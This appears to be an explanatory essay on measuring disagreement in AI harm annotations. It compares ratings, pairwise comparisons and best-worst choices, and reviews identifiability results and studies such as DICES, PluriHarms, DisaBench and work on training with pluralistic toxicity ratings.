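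Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm would be a poor choice for finding the line, because they designed it to ignore the average level of the items. Only ratings provide information about that level, and it doesn't affect which items are best. An early version counted this information as a benefit and so collected too many ratings. But a developer building a filter needs to know the level. An algorithm for that purpose should keep collecting ratings of answers close to the line, where annotators' replies are most evenly split and so most informative.

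### Strictness comes back

Comparisons are attractive partly because they cancel differences in how strict people are, but any question about acceptability brings those differences back. Sawtooth Software warns in the documentation for its survey program Lighthouse Studio that anchored scores can have much the same problems as ratings if one group of people is generally more positive or agreeable than another.

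Each annotator's line works like a cutpoint on a rating scale, so it leaves the same ambiguity as ratings. P may reject B because B seems more harmful to P than to Q, or because P applies the word "unacceptable" at a lower level of harm. Adding comparisons doesn't resolve this, because both differences cancel out in comparisons.

A model with one line for everyone, as in both papers on combined designs, treats the difference between P and Q as random error. With one vote each way, it puts B exactly on the line. Goldberger and Rudi tested their algorithm on simulated evaluators with two different thresholds and found no clear loss in its accuracy at picking the best items, but a filter's cutoff would still depend on how many strict and lenient people happened to take part.

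As a partial solution, Sawtooth Software suggests that researchers who want to sort people into groups do so using the unanchored scores, then use the anchored scores to describe the groups. A safety team could similarly use comparisons to rank the answers and estimate separately where each annotator draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable, so that differences in strictness can't distort the ranking.

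A yes-or-no anchor brings back fewer of the annotators' response habits than a full rating scale does. It has one cutpoint where a five-point scale has four, so a preference for the ends or the middle of a scale has no effect, though a tendency to agree still does. To measure how far the wording shifts the line between acceptable and unacceptable, a study could ask a random half of the annotators whether an answer is acceptable and the other half whether it is unacceptable.

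## What each format can reveal about disagreement

Annotators may give different replies about the same item for four reasons. They may disagree about level, as P and Q do, or about order, as R does with the other two. Their replies may also differ because of random error, since a misreading or a passing mood can change someone's reply from one hour to the next. Finally, an annotator may have no firm judgement, perhaps because the text is unclear or because two answers are harmful in such different ways that the annotator can't compare them, but will still reply if the form requires it.

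Each source of disagreement calls for a different response. Random error averages out if the developer asks more people. More responses won't resolve lasting disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose view counts or give different users different settings. If people have no firm judgement, the developer needs a clearer question or annotators who know the subject.

An annotator who has no firm judgement is different from one who makes errors. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), an economics paper, models people with incomplete preferences as never choosing an option they consider worse than another available option, and picking at random among the rest. For example, an annotator might be sure that D is the most harmful answer but unable to rank A, B and C. They would then pick D as the most harmful every time and pick the least harmful at random from the other three. In the Bradley-Terry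 model, by contrast, everyone has a complete order and makes some errors on every pair, with fewer errors when the gap between the two answers is larger.

### P, Q and R in each format

| Source of the difference | Ratings | Pairwise comparisons | Best-worst choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level disagreement (P and Q) | Visible, but mixed with response style | Invisible | Invisible |
| Order disagreement (R against P and Q) | Visible unless ratings tie | Visible if the developer knows who gave each reply | Visible for the items people pick |
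| Random error | Needs repeated questions | Needs repeated questions | Needs repeated questions |
| No firm judgement | Needs a "cannot say" option | Needs a "cannot say" option | Needs a "cannot say" option |

The ratings don't show whether R gave answer A a 4 by mistake. They also don't show whether someone who gave a 3 carefully judged the harm to be moderate or had no idea and picked the middle of the scale.

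In pairwise comparisons, R's choices among A, B and C fit a single order, but this is weak evidence that R wasn't guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a consistent order 75 percent of the time, because only two of the eight possible results are circular.

In a single best-worst question about all four answers, R's choice of C as the least harmful shows that R reverses A and C. It doesn't show that R also reverses A and B, because R picked neither.

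### Why comparisons never show the level

The choice models use only the gaps in perceived harm between answers, so they can't distinguish P from Q if P finds every answer more harmful than Q does by the same amount. Ranking a whole set or recording how much worse one answer is than another doesn't help, because those replies also depend only on gaps. Collecting more comparisons and recording who made each one doesn't help either.

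*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) estimates how much different people value different AI models. Because comparisons do not determine absolute levels, the paper sets the value of one reference model to zero for every person and task. This does not affect the ranking of the models, but in harm data it would erase the difference between P and Q.

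A "cannot say" button doesn't reveal how harmful a rater finds the answers, either. Someone who finds two answers equally appalling and someone who finds them equally harmless might both press it.

Ratings do respond to the level, but they mix it with personal cutpoints, and adding an anchor to comparisons brings back the same ambiguity.

### Three ways to get a 50-50 split

Suppose a large group of annotators compares answers A and C, and half pick each one. The group could consist of people with firm opinions who split evenly, people whose opinions change from moment to moment, or people who have no opinion and guess because the form requires a choice.

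| Group | Share picking C | Two different people disagree | Same person changes on a repeat | Share choosing "cannot say" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, evenly split | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Opinions change at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| No judgement, so they guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each person answers once and has to choose, the developer sees only the first two columns of figures, which are the same for all three groups.

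Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such data leave open. For a given pair, let m be a person's lasting tendency, from −1 for someone who always picks A to 1 for someone who always picks C. The average of m across people is μ, and its variance, τ, measures lasting disagreement. The third quantity, α, is the probability that a reply would be something other than a definite choice, such as a tie or a refusal, if the form allowed it. They assume that people forced to choose in such cases pick each answer half the time. The share of votes for C is then

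(1 + μ)/2,

which doesn't contain τ or α. Any α up to 1 − |μ| fits the same votes, and so does any τ up to 1 − α − μ².

The same uncertainty affects uneven votes. If 70 percent of votes go to C, then μ is 0.4. Everyone might pick C 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of people might always pick C and 30 percent always pick A. Or 40 percent might firmly pick C while the other 60 percent guess. More anonymous votes would measure the 70 percent more precisely but would not help to choose between these explanations.

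### What repeats and "cannot say" add

Asking the same people again reveals the lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

τ = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's two replies).

This gives the firm group 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1, the highest possible value, and the other two groups 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. A "cannot say" option separates those two groups by measuring α directly. The developer needs both additions to recover all three quantities, but can collect them on a smaller sample than the main votes.

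Between the extremes, a single repeat can't distinguish a mix of firm and random annotators from a group in which everyone has a leaning but sometimes departs from it. If half the annotators are firm and evenly split, and the other half choose at random, a quarter of all replies will change on a repeat, so τ is 0.5. τ would also be 0.5 if everyone followed a leaning about 85 percent of the time, with half leaning each way. A third reply from each person wouldn't distinguish these cases either. With four replies, all four would match for 56 percent of people in the first case and 53 percent in the second, a difference that would take a large sample to detect.

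The formula assumes that a person's two replies are independent once we know that person's tendency. People who remember their first reply and repeat it will look firmer than they are, so the developer should leave time between the questions. An annotator who always picks the answer on the left will also look firm unless the developer swaps the two answers' positions the second time.

Even a correct value of τ doesn't show what people disagree about. Saravanan and colleagues note that steady differences may reflect different values or just different readings of the instructions. A "cannot say" response may mean that two answers are equally harmful, or that the annotator can't compare them or would prefer not to answer. People also differ in how readily they choose this option, as they do with ties, so including it brings back some differences in response style.

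Saravanan and colleagues also simulated pairs that each called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, serving groups separately, or asking for more information. The pairs had matching vote shares, so a rule based on anonymous votes chose the right action barely more often than chance. Repeated judgments identified the pairs with lasting disagreement, and "cannot say" responses identified those with many undecided people. Both were needed to reliably separate all three kinds of pair. Because the simulated annotators followed the paper's own model, the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether people behave as the model assumes.

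### Two camps with opposite views

Repeats on a single pair show that people disagree, but a developer may also want to know what the different views are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, asked whether anonymous choices can reveal the mix of views in a population. They describe each answer by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, b. For harm, the features might be how easily someone could carry out what the answer describes and how many people it could hurt. If d is the list of feature differences between answers i and j, a person with weights b picks i as more harmful with probability

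σ(b·d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·d)),

where b·d multiplies each weight by its feature difference and adds up the results. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the severity gap written as b·d.

Now suppose that half the population has weights b and the other half has −b. The share picking i is

½σ(b·d) + ½σ(−b·d) = ½,

because σ(−z) always equals 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair of answers, and doubling everyone's weights doesn't change it. If all the weights are zero, so that everyone guesses, the share is also ½. Two passionate camps, two mild camps and a population of guessers therefore produce the same data, even with infinitely many people who each make one choice.

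Exactly opposite weights are unlikely for harm as a whole, because few people think an answer is safer if it hurts more people. They are more plausible when answers trade one kind of harm for another. This may be true of A, B and C, which P and R rank in opposite orders.

The proof doesn't restrict what kind of mix the population might contain, and a developer who can narrow this down may do better. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model, anonymous pairwise comparisons among at least five items almost always determine both groups' scores. The exceptions are special combinations of scores and group sizes, such as equal-sized groups with exactly opposite views. But the result assumes that the developer has the exact vote shares, which would take unlimited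 data, and knows there are two groups, when real annotators may form five or none.

### Choosing among three answers

Suppose half the annotators judge like P and half like R, with a severity gap of 2 between neighbouring answers. The two groups become visible if people choose the most harmful of three answers.

| Annotators | Pick A | Pick B | Pick C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge like P | 2% | 12% | 87% |
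| Judge like R | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Both camps together | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone guesses | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every pairwise vote among these answers would still split 50-50. But both camps rank B second, so they would rarely pick it as best, whereas people guessing at random would pick it a third of the time.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove a general result of this kind, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to AI feedback. If people choose from at least three options, the whole distribution of weights is identifiable from one choice per person, without assuming a particular number of groups or shape. The theorem has several conditions:

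- Each person's choices follow the standard formula, exp(severity) divided by the sum over the set, with severity a weighted sum of known features.
- The features vary continuously over a region around zero, so the answers must differ in many combinations, including by small amounts.
- People's weights are unrelated to the features of the answers they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of powers of the weights to determine the distribution. Normal distributions meet this condition.

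Random assignment of answers helps meet the third condition, but the condition can still fail if annotators choose their own topics, or if the people most disturbed by violent content stop taking part. The first condition is harder to check, because a reward model learns its own features from the text. Chidambaram and colleagues leave other kinds of reward model as an open question.

The guarantee is weaker without features. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) give each item a separate score in each group and show that choices or rankings from sets of up to three items can fail to identify even two groups. Full rankings of four items are enough to identify two groups, and so are choices from sets of two, three and four items combined. Zhang and colleagues prove that choices from sets of three again fail only in special cases if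 there are at least four items in total.

Chidambaram and colleagues compared two-way and three-way choices using simulated users with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The researchers then sorted the users into groups and trained a language model for each group. For the opposite personalities, the best model predicted choices correctly 51.5 and 55.0 percent of the time with two-way choices, and 58.4 percent for both with three-way choices. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 percent. Models trained with the users' true personalities reached 71 to 77 percent, so the third option recovered only part of the missing accuracy. Some of the gain may have come simply from the extra information in a choice among three options.

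### What this means for best-worst choices

A best-worst reply about three or more answers includes a choice of the most harmful one. If annotators make that choice first, as one version of the sequential model assumes, the theorem by Fox and colleagues applies to it, and the choice of the least harmful answer adds evidence. In the maximum-difference model, the probability of picking an answer as the most harmful has a different formula, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. The two camps are still detectable, because with the same gaps of 2, each camp's preferred order would make up about 39 percent of all replies, whereas guessers would give each of the six possible orders 17 percent of the time.

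Zhao and Xia's result requires a full ranking. With four answers, a best-worst choice provides one only if the developer also asks people to rank the middle two. The result would then apply if people rank by repeatedly picking the most harmful of the remaining answers.

The usual scoring methods discard this evidence. Suppose the camps are equal in size and make no errors. Half the annotators pick A as most harmful and C as least, the other half do the reverse, and nobody picks B. All three answers then get a counting score of zero, and a maxdiff model with one severity per answer also rates them as equally severe. Splitting the replies into anonymous pairs gives a 50-50 vote on every pair. To find the camps, a developer has to keep each reply whole and fit a model that allows for different views.

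Anonymous best-worst choices also don't show whether the camps consist of different people. The data would look the same if every annotator judged like P on some days and like R on others. Finding out requires questioning the same annotators more than once.

### Averages from anonymous choices

Anonymous pairwise choices also don't provide the average severity across all annotators, which might be enough for a developer who doesn't need to identify the groups that disagree. Suppose two-thirds of annotators find answer i more harmful than j by 1.5 units, and the rest find j more harmful by 4. On average, j is more harmful by a third of a unit. Yet i gets 55 percent of the votes for the more harmful answer, because beyond a certain point a stronger feeling barely changes how someone votes. A population in which everyone finds i more harmful by 0.2 units would also give i 55 percent, even though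 i would then be the more harmful answer on average.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that with at least two groups of people, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices. They add that, with unlimited data, the rewards from standard training instead rank answers by Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. In harm data, an answer that many people find slightly worse can therefore rank as more harmful than one that a minority finds dangerous.

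Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average but the highest Borda count. Its lead is tiny because it wins only 50.3 percent of comparisons with each alternative, but more data would not reverse it.

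Borda counts also depend on which alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. This could change the ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. Similarly, the same two answers could rank in opposite orders in a harm dataset with many refusals and one with many violent answers, even if the annotators had the same views.

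Repeated comparisons by the same person can recover the average, because they show how strongly that person leans. The obvious estimate is the logarithm of the person's odds, but someone who picks i four times out of four would get an infinite gap. One method from Aiyer and Shao avoids this. If a person picks i in w of n repeats, it estimates the gap as

H(w) − H(n − w),

where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Four picks out of four give 2.08, and three out of four give 0.83. For a true gap of 1, the estimates average 0.89 with four repeats and 0.98 with eight. Detecting an average difference half as large takes only a fixed number of extra repeats per person, but about four times as many people.

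Existing data rarely contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of one question. Their method also assumes that all annotators are equally consistent. If they aren't, the estimated average gives too much weight to the more consistent ones.

### Annotators with many answers

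Even if annotators never answer the same question twice, their replies to different questions can help distinguish a slip from a real disagreement. If R judges detailed instructions to be worse than vague threats on ten different prompts, a slip is an unlikely explanation. To use this evidence, the developer has to record which replies came from the same person, though an anonymous ID is enough.

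A latent-class model assumes that people belong to a few classes with different views, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. The probability of one person's whole record is

P(record) = Σ_k s_k × P(reply 1 | k) × P(reply 2 | k) × …,

where s_k is the share of people in class k. The probabilities are multiplied within each class because a person stays in the same class throughout. Without IDs, the model has to treat every reply as if it came from a new person, so it can't use the pattern across replies.

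Suppose half the annotators judge like P and half like R, and each person follows their class's view 80 percent of the time. After one reply that fits R's view, the chance that the person belongs to R's class is 80 percent. After three such replies, it is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98 percent. Even with seven replies that fit R's view and three that fit P's, it is above 99 percent.

In practice, the developer has to estimate each class's views and who belongs to it at the same time. The usual method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at each class's scores. It then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each class, refits the scores with those probabilities as weights, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. The final estimates can depend on the initial guess.

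Chidambaram and colleagues use this method to train a separate language model for each class. They tested it on 1,500 simulated users who each answered 32 opinion questions, based on real survey results from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. For all four countries, the best class model separated preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin than a single model for everyone. But it picked the preferred answer more often than the single model for Britain and Pakistan, and slightly less often for Indonesia and Mexico.

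The model that Fox and colleagues studied, also called a mixed-logit model, lets the weights vary continuously from person to person. It replaces the sum over classes with an integral over all possible weights. Researchers often assume the weights are normally distributed, which suits a population where most people are near the middle and a few hold stronger views. If the population is split into two camps, a normal distribution can place most people between them, where hardly anyone is. Latent classes show such camps more clearly but may divide a smooth range of opinion into artificial groups.

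*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains that low-rank reward models learn a small number of shared reward functions that together cover the differences among annotators. Each person can then have an individual mixture of those functions.

With enough varied replies from one person, a developer could estimate that person's weights without grouping people into classes. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and that the developer must know how often the person would choose each answer. That may be feasible for two or three kinds of harm, but not for a reward model with thousands of features. Latent-class, mixed-logit and low-rank models need fewer replies from each person because they also learn from other people's replies.

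The classes can still be misleading. If some annotators are steady and others careless, a model may put them in separate classes even though both groups have the same order of preference. A model fitted to comparative data will also put P and Q in the same class, while one fitted to ratings may separate them without showing why they differ.

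## Disagreement in harm ratings and in models trained on them

A typical annotation project has three to five people judge each conversation, which is too few to show how opinion divides. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more judgements so that they could treat disagreement about safety as information instead of averaging it away as error. In every conversation they used, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one set, 123 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. Another 173 people, in the US and India, each judged part of a second set of 990, with 60 to 70 people per conversation.

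The annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a list of questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it could lead to serious harm or incite hatred. A "yes" to any question marked the reply as unsafe. In the smaller set, just over 60 percent of the overall judgements were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

These answers don't measure severity, but they can still reveal some disagreements about which items are more harmful. In the invented example, P flags everything that Q flags, as P would if they differed only in strictness. But P flags C and not A, while R flags A and not C, which a difference in strictness alone can't explain.

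The same check works on the expert labels that Aroyo and colleagues collected for the 350 conversations. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34 percent of the conversations. They said "unsafe" where the crowd said "safe" on 30 percent, and the reverse on only 4 percent. The conversations the experts called unsafe therefore include nearly all those the crowd called unsafe, which suggests that the experts were mostly stricter and only occasionally ranked the conversations' harmfulness differently. A majority vote exaggerates this kind of gap, because a conversation that 45 percent of the crowd called unsafe still counts as safe.

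Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes, poor questions and unclear items. They removed 19 of the 123 annotators, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. The second rule probably catches careless people, but it could also remove someone with a very high or very low threshold for harm. *SimBench* (2025) uses the larger set to test whether language models can simulate people's answers, and a model that matched the distribution of answers exactly would also reproduce the careless ones.

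### Ratings from 0 to 100

*PluriHarms* has a severity scale, which DICES lacks. Its 100 annotators, all in the US, each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, assuming that an AI assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a request for help with trafficking children was the example for 100. Annotators were told to place everything else between the two according to their own values.

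The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 prompts at 11 levels of harm, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then picked 150 of the results, nearly two-thirds of them from the three middle levels. People's ratings broadly followed the intended levels, with a correlation of 0.59, and people disagreed more from the middle of the range to fairly near the top. One disputed prompt, which either a researcher or a person in danger could send, asks which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm.

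Part of this pattern follows from the 0-to-100 scale. If the average rating is m, the variance can't exceed m × (100 − m), so the standard deviation can reach 50 points when the average is 50 but only about 27 when it is 92, the average for three clearly harmful prompts that the researchers added as a check. People who disagree about how harmful those prompts are have little room to show it in their ratings.

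### How much of the trait effect could be scale use?

The researchers then fitted separate models to predict ratings from the features of the prompts and from the traits of the annotators, such as education, politics, empathy and experience of online abuse.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Annotator traits | 2.3% |
| Annotator traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |

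People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men and people with more education or more liberal politics gave lower ones. A person's traits stay the same across all 150 prompts, so in these models they can only raise or lower all of that person's ratings together. The 2.3 and 6.9 percent therefore measure only differences in people's overall rating levels, all of which could in principle come from how they use the scale. The researchers standardised the ratings across all participants at once, which does not remove these differences.

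Chance may account for some of the 6.9 percent. That model uses 24 predictors to describe the average ratings of 100 people, and 24 random numbers per person would explain about a quarter of the differences between those averages. The trait models also include a separate baseline for each prompt but not for each person, so one person's 150 ratings count as independent evidence about the effect of a trait such as education. This makes the statistical significance of individual traits less convincing.

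Another model lets traits change how much weight people give to particular features, so it can also capture disagreement about which items are more harmful. The effects were small. In the largest, at 0.036 standard deviations, people who valued authority and power more reacted more strongly to sexual content. The same people reacted less strongly to harm to children. If sexual content raises ratings on average, as harm to children does, stretching the scale could not produce this pattern, because it would strengthen both reactions.

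Other effects look more like differences in how groups use the rating scale. White participants reacted slightly more strongly than others to harm to children, self-harm and criminal activity, by 0.031 to 0.034 standard deviations. All three features raise ratings in general, so a group that used more of the scale would show this pattern. The pattern could also reflect a real difference in concern.

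The tests of AI systems in *PluriHarms* leave the same question open. GPT-4.1 was given ratings of 100 prompts and predicted ratings of the other 50. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 25.4 points when it was given everyone's average ratings, and by 19.6 when it was given the individual's own ratings. The error would also have fallen if the model had learned only which people tend to give high numbers and which tend to give low ones.

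In another version, GPT-4.1 turned a person's ratings into a written list of their values and used the list to make predictions. The error was 23.3 points, compared with 26.0 for a list based on the average ratings. The researchers suspect that such lists miss some of what drives people's judgements. But the lists also contain little information about how someone uses the rating scale, and losing that information could explain part of the difference. Subtracting each person's average rating before the test would show how much of the benefit remains.

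Most of the variation is unexplained. Each person rated each prompt only once, so the data don't show how much of the unexplained variation is lasting disagreement about particular prompts and how much is random error.

### Higher scores and higher severity

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how people use the rating scale from how they respond to severity. They analysed ratings from people of different ethnicities, ages and genders, who scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained experts had also labelled each image, together with its prompt, as safe or unsafe.

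For each score, the researchers calculated the share of images with that score that the experts called unsafe. If a group's higher scores mean higher severity, this share should rise at every step. It rose least reliably for Latinx and East Asian groups. Among East Asian participants as a whole, images with a score of 3 were not consistently more likely to be unsafe than those with a 1. Yet these groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as the others did, so the inconsistency was in the finer steps of the scale.

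When the researchers replaced the experts' labels with the other participants' judgements, Black groups had the lowest scores on both measures, although they hadn't stood out in this way against the experts. If these groups had only used numbers in an unusual way, their scores should have been lower under either standard. A difference of opinion between them and the other participants is a better explanation, though the measures can't show what the difference is.

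Response style also affects the measure of finer steps. Suppose two people separate safe and unsafe images perfectly. The first gives safe images 0 or 1 and unsafe ones 2, 3 or 4. The second gives safe images 0 to 3 and unsafe ones 4. Mishra and colleagues' formula gives the first person a score of 1 and the second 0.67, because the score is higher when the line between safe and unsafe is near the middle of the scale. Mishra and colleagues advise against using low scores to exclude groups and recommend looking at the disputed items.

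### Agreement on categories, disagreement on answers

The annotators for *DisaBench*, a Microsoft test of how language models treat disabled people, seem to have used the rating scale differently but ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order. Four annotators, all with experience of disability, rated 175 prompts from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of the 12 categories had a correlation of 0.99, which allows only one or two swaps between neighbouring categories.

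This result comes from four people, some of whom wrote the paper, so it is more an illustration than an estimate of how often people rank the categories in the same order. The rankings also compare averages over 10 to 32 prompts, so opposite views of individual prompts can cancel out. Suppose one annotator rates two prompts about pity as 2 and 4, and another rates them as 4 and 2. Both give the category an average of 3, although they disagree about which prompt is worse.

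The annotators agreed much less about single answers. Pairs of annotators labelled 525 answers from three models as harmful or safe and disagreed on 143 (27 percent). The average kappa was 0.31. Kappa was lowest for answers that pity or glorify disabled people (0.09) and for those that ignore a disability where it matters (0.18). Some of these disputes may come from level disagreement, since a person with a median of 4 will probably call more answers harmful than a person with a median of 2. But level disagreement can't be the whole explanation unless it affects some categories more than others. *DisaBench* attributes the concentration of disagreement in some categories to harms that disabled people themselves dispute.

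A fifth person reviewed the 143 disputed answers and judged 57 of them harmful, which made the overall harm rate 23.6 percent. The rate would have been 40 percent if the fifth person had always sided with the stricter annotator, and about 13 percent if they had always sided with the more lenient one. The three models ranked in the same order whether the researchers counted all the answers or only those the annotators had agreed on.

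### Disagreement in training data

Before training, developers usually combine several people's ratings into one label, and often merge points on the scale as well. For example, *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) collected labels for 1,275 prompts that an earlier classifier had found hard to judge, using a four-point scale: completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, and completely harmful. People who labelled the same prompt usually differed by only one step. The researchers merged the four labels into two for training, so the merged labels no longer show which prompts people were unsure about. Agreement after merging, measured by kappa, was 0.55.

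Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how such reductions affect the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. For each quality, such as toxicity, people said how much they agreed that an answer showed it, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

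The main comparisons use only the 5,475 toxicity ratings, about three for each of 1,761 answers. Ali and colleagues prepared these ratings in several ways and used each version to train seven small and medium-sized models with DPO, which does not train a separate reward model. They then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
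|---|---|
| All ratings, five points | −0.242 |
| All ratings, merged into three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, merged into two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote on each answer | −0.158 |
| One person's rating of each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale reduced it 22 percent more than a two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information, and that using this information makes models safer.

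Differences in the amount of data could also explain the results. The version with all ratings has about three labels per answer, while the versions that combine ratings have at most one. People disagreed about roughly 85 percent of answers, so the last version, which requires full agreement, has only about 260 answers with one label each. A model trained on less than a twentieth as many labels as the version with all ratings would probably do worse even if disagreement contained no information. The paper does not give the number of training pairs in each version.

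Averaging is the most informative comparison because, like majority voting, it leaves one label per answer and removes the disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Most of the advantage over majority voting therefore seems to come from using all the ratings to estimate how toxic an answer is, and doesn't depend on preserving different opinions.

Majority voting is a weak method with so few people. The vote is tied if two people rate an answer differently or three people give three different ratings, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. The "majority vote" is then one person's rating, which may be why its result (−0.158) is so close to that of using one person's rating throughout (−0.146). With 100 ratings per answer, as in *PluriHarms*, majority voting might do much better.

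### Five points or two

The comparison of scales also has limits, because everyone answered on the five-point scale and the researchers merged the answers into fewer categories afterwards. People offered only "toxic" and "not toxic" may draw the line somewhere else, and may answer faster or more consistently. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that merging may not preserve what people meant, and suggest collecting ratings on each scale directly.

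The two-point version also leaves out every "neutral" rating. Merging the remaining ratings can reduce the number of training pairs further, because DPO needs a better and a worse answer in each pair. An answer rated "disagree" and one rated "strongly disagree" can form a pair in the five-point version but are tied in the two-point version. The 22 percent may therefore reflect the amount of training data as well as the detail in each rating. Drawing the same number of pairs from every version would separate these two effects.

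The experiment did not test direct pairwise comparisons or best-worst choices. Its training pairs come from ratings. Each person rated only five randomly chosen answers, so the two ratings behind a pair will often come from different people, and an answer can lose because a stricter person rated it. Direct comparisons would avoid this problem, so the advantage of the five-point scale over the two-point scale is not evidence that ratings make better training data than choices.

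### A less toxic model can still have one opinion

Training on everyone's ratings doesn't make a model represent everyone's views. Suppose two-thirds of the training pairs favour answer i over answer j, and the rest favour j. This 2-to-1 split leads training to settle on a score gap of about 0.69. Majority voting would make every pair favour i, and training would keep widening the gap. Including the minority's ratings weakens the model's preference for i, but the model still has a single preference, and nothing in it records that a third of people prefer j.

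The test also relied on a single definition of toxicity. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer against it, and agreed with two human experts on 85 percent of a sample of 50 answers. A model could get an excellent score by giving everyone the same bland reply. To measure whether a model still reflects different views, researchers would have to check whether it can predict different people's judgements, as *PluriHarms* does, or whether it can adapt its answers to those people.

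Another experiment by Ali and colleagues comes closer to this by training separate models on the ratings of different groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by 0.035 than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. This difference is small compared with those in the table, but a uniform gap between men's and women's ratings should mostly cancel when the researchers turn each group's ratings into better and worse answers. The men and women may therefore also have ordered the answers differently. Agreement within each group was low, with an alpha of 0.38 for both, so neither model represents a view that all men or all women share.

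### No study with all three formats

The clearest way to separate differences in how people use a rating scale from differences of opinion would be to have the same people judge the same harmful answers with ratings, pairwise comparisons and best-worst choices. A limited search found no study that does this. The study of Dutch tweets used all three formats, but to judge emotion rather than harm, and Poletto and colleagues' work on hate speech did not include pairwise comparisons.

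Such a study could start with a few dozen of the *PluriHarms* prompts. If White participants react more strongly to three kinds of danger only because they use more of the scale, that difference should disappear when people just choose which prompt is worse. If they feel larger differences between prompts, their choices should become more one-sided, although greater consistency would have the same effect. Reversals like R's should appear in every format if they are real. Repeating some questions would show which are slips. The researchers would also need to vary which format comes first.
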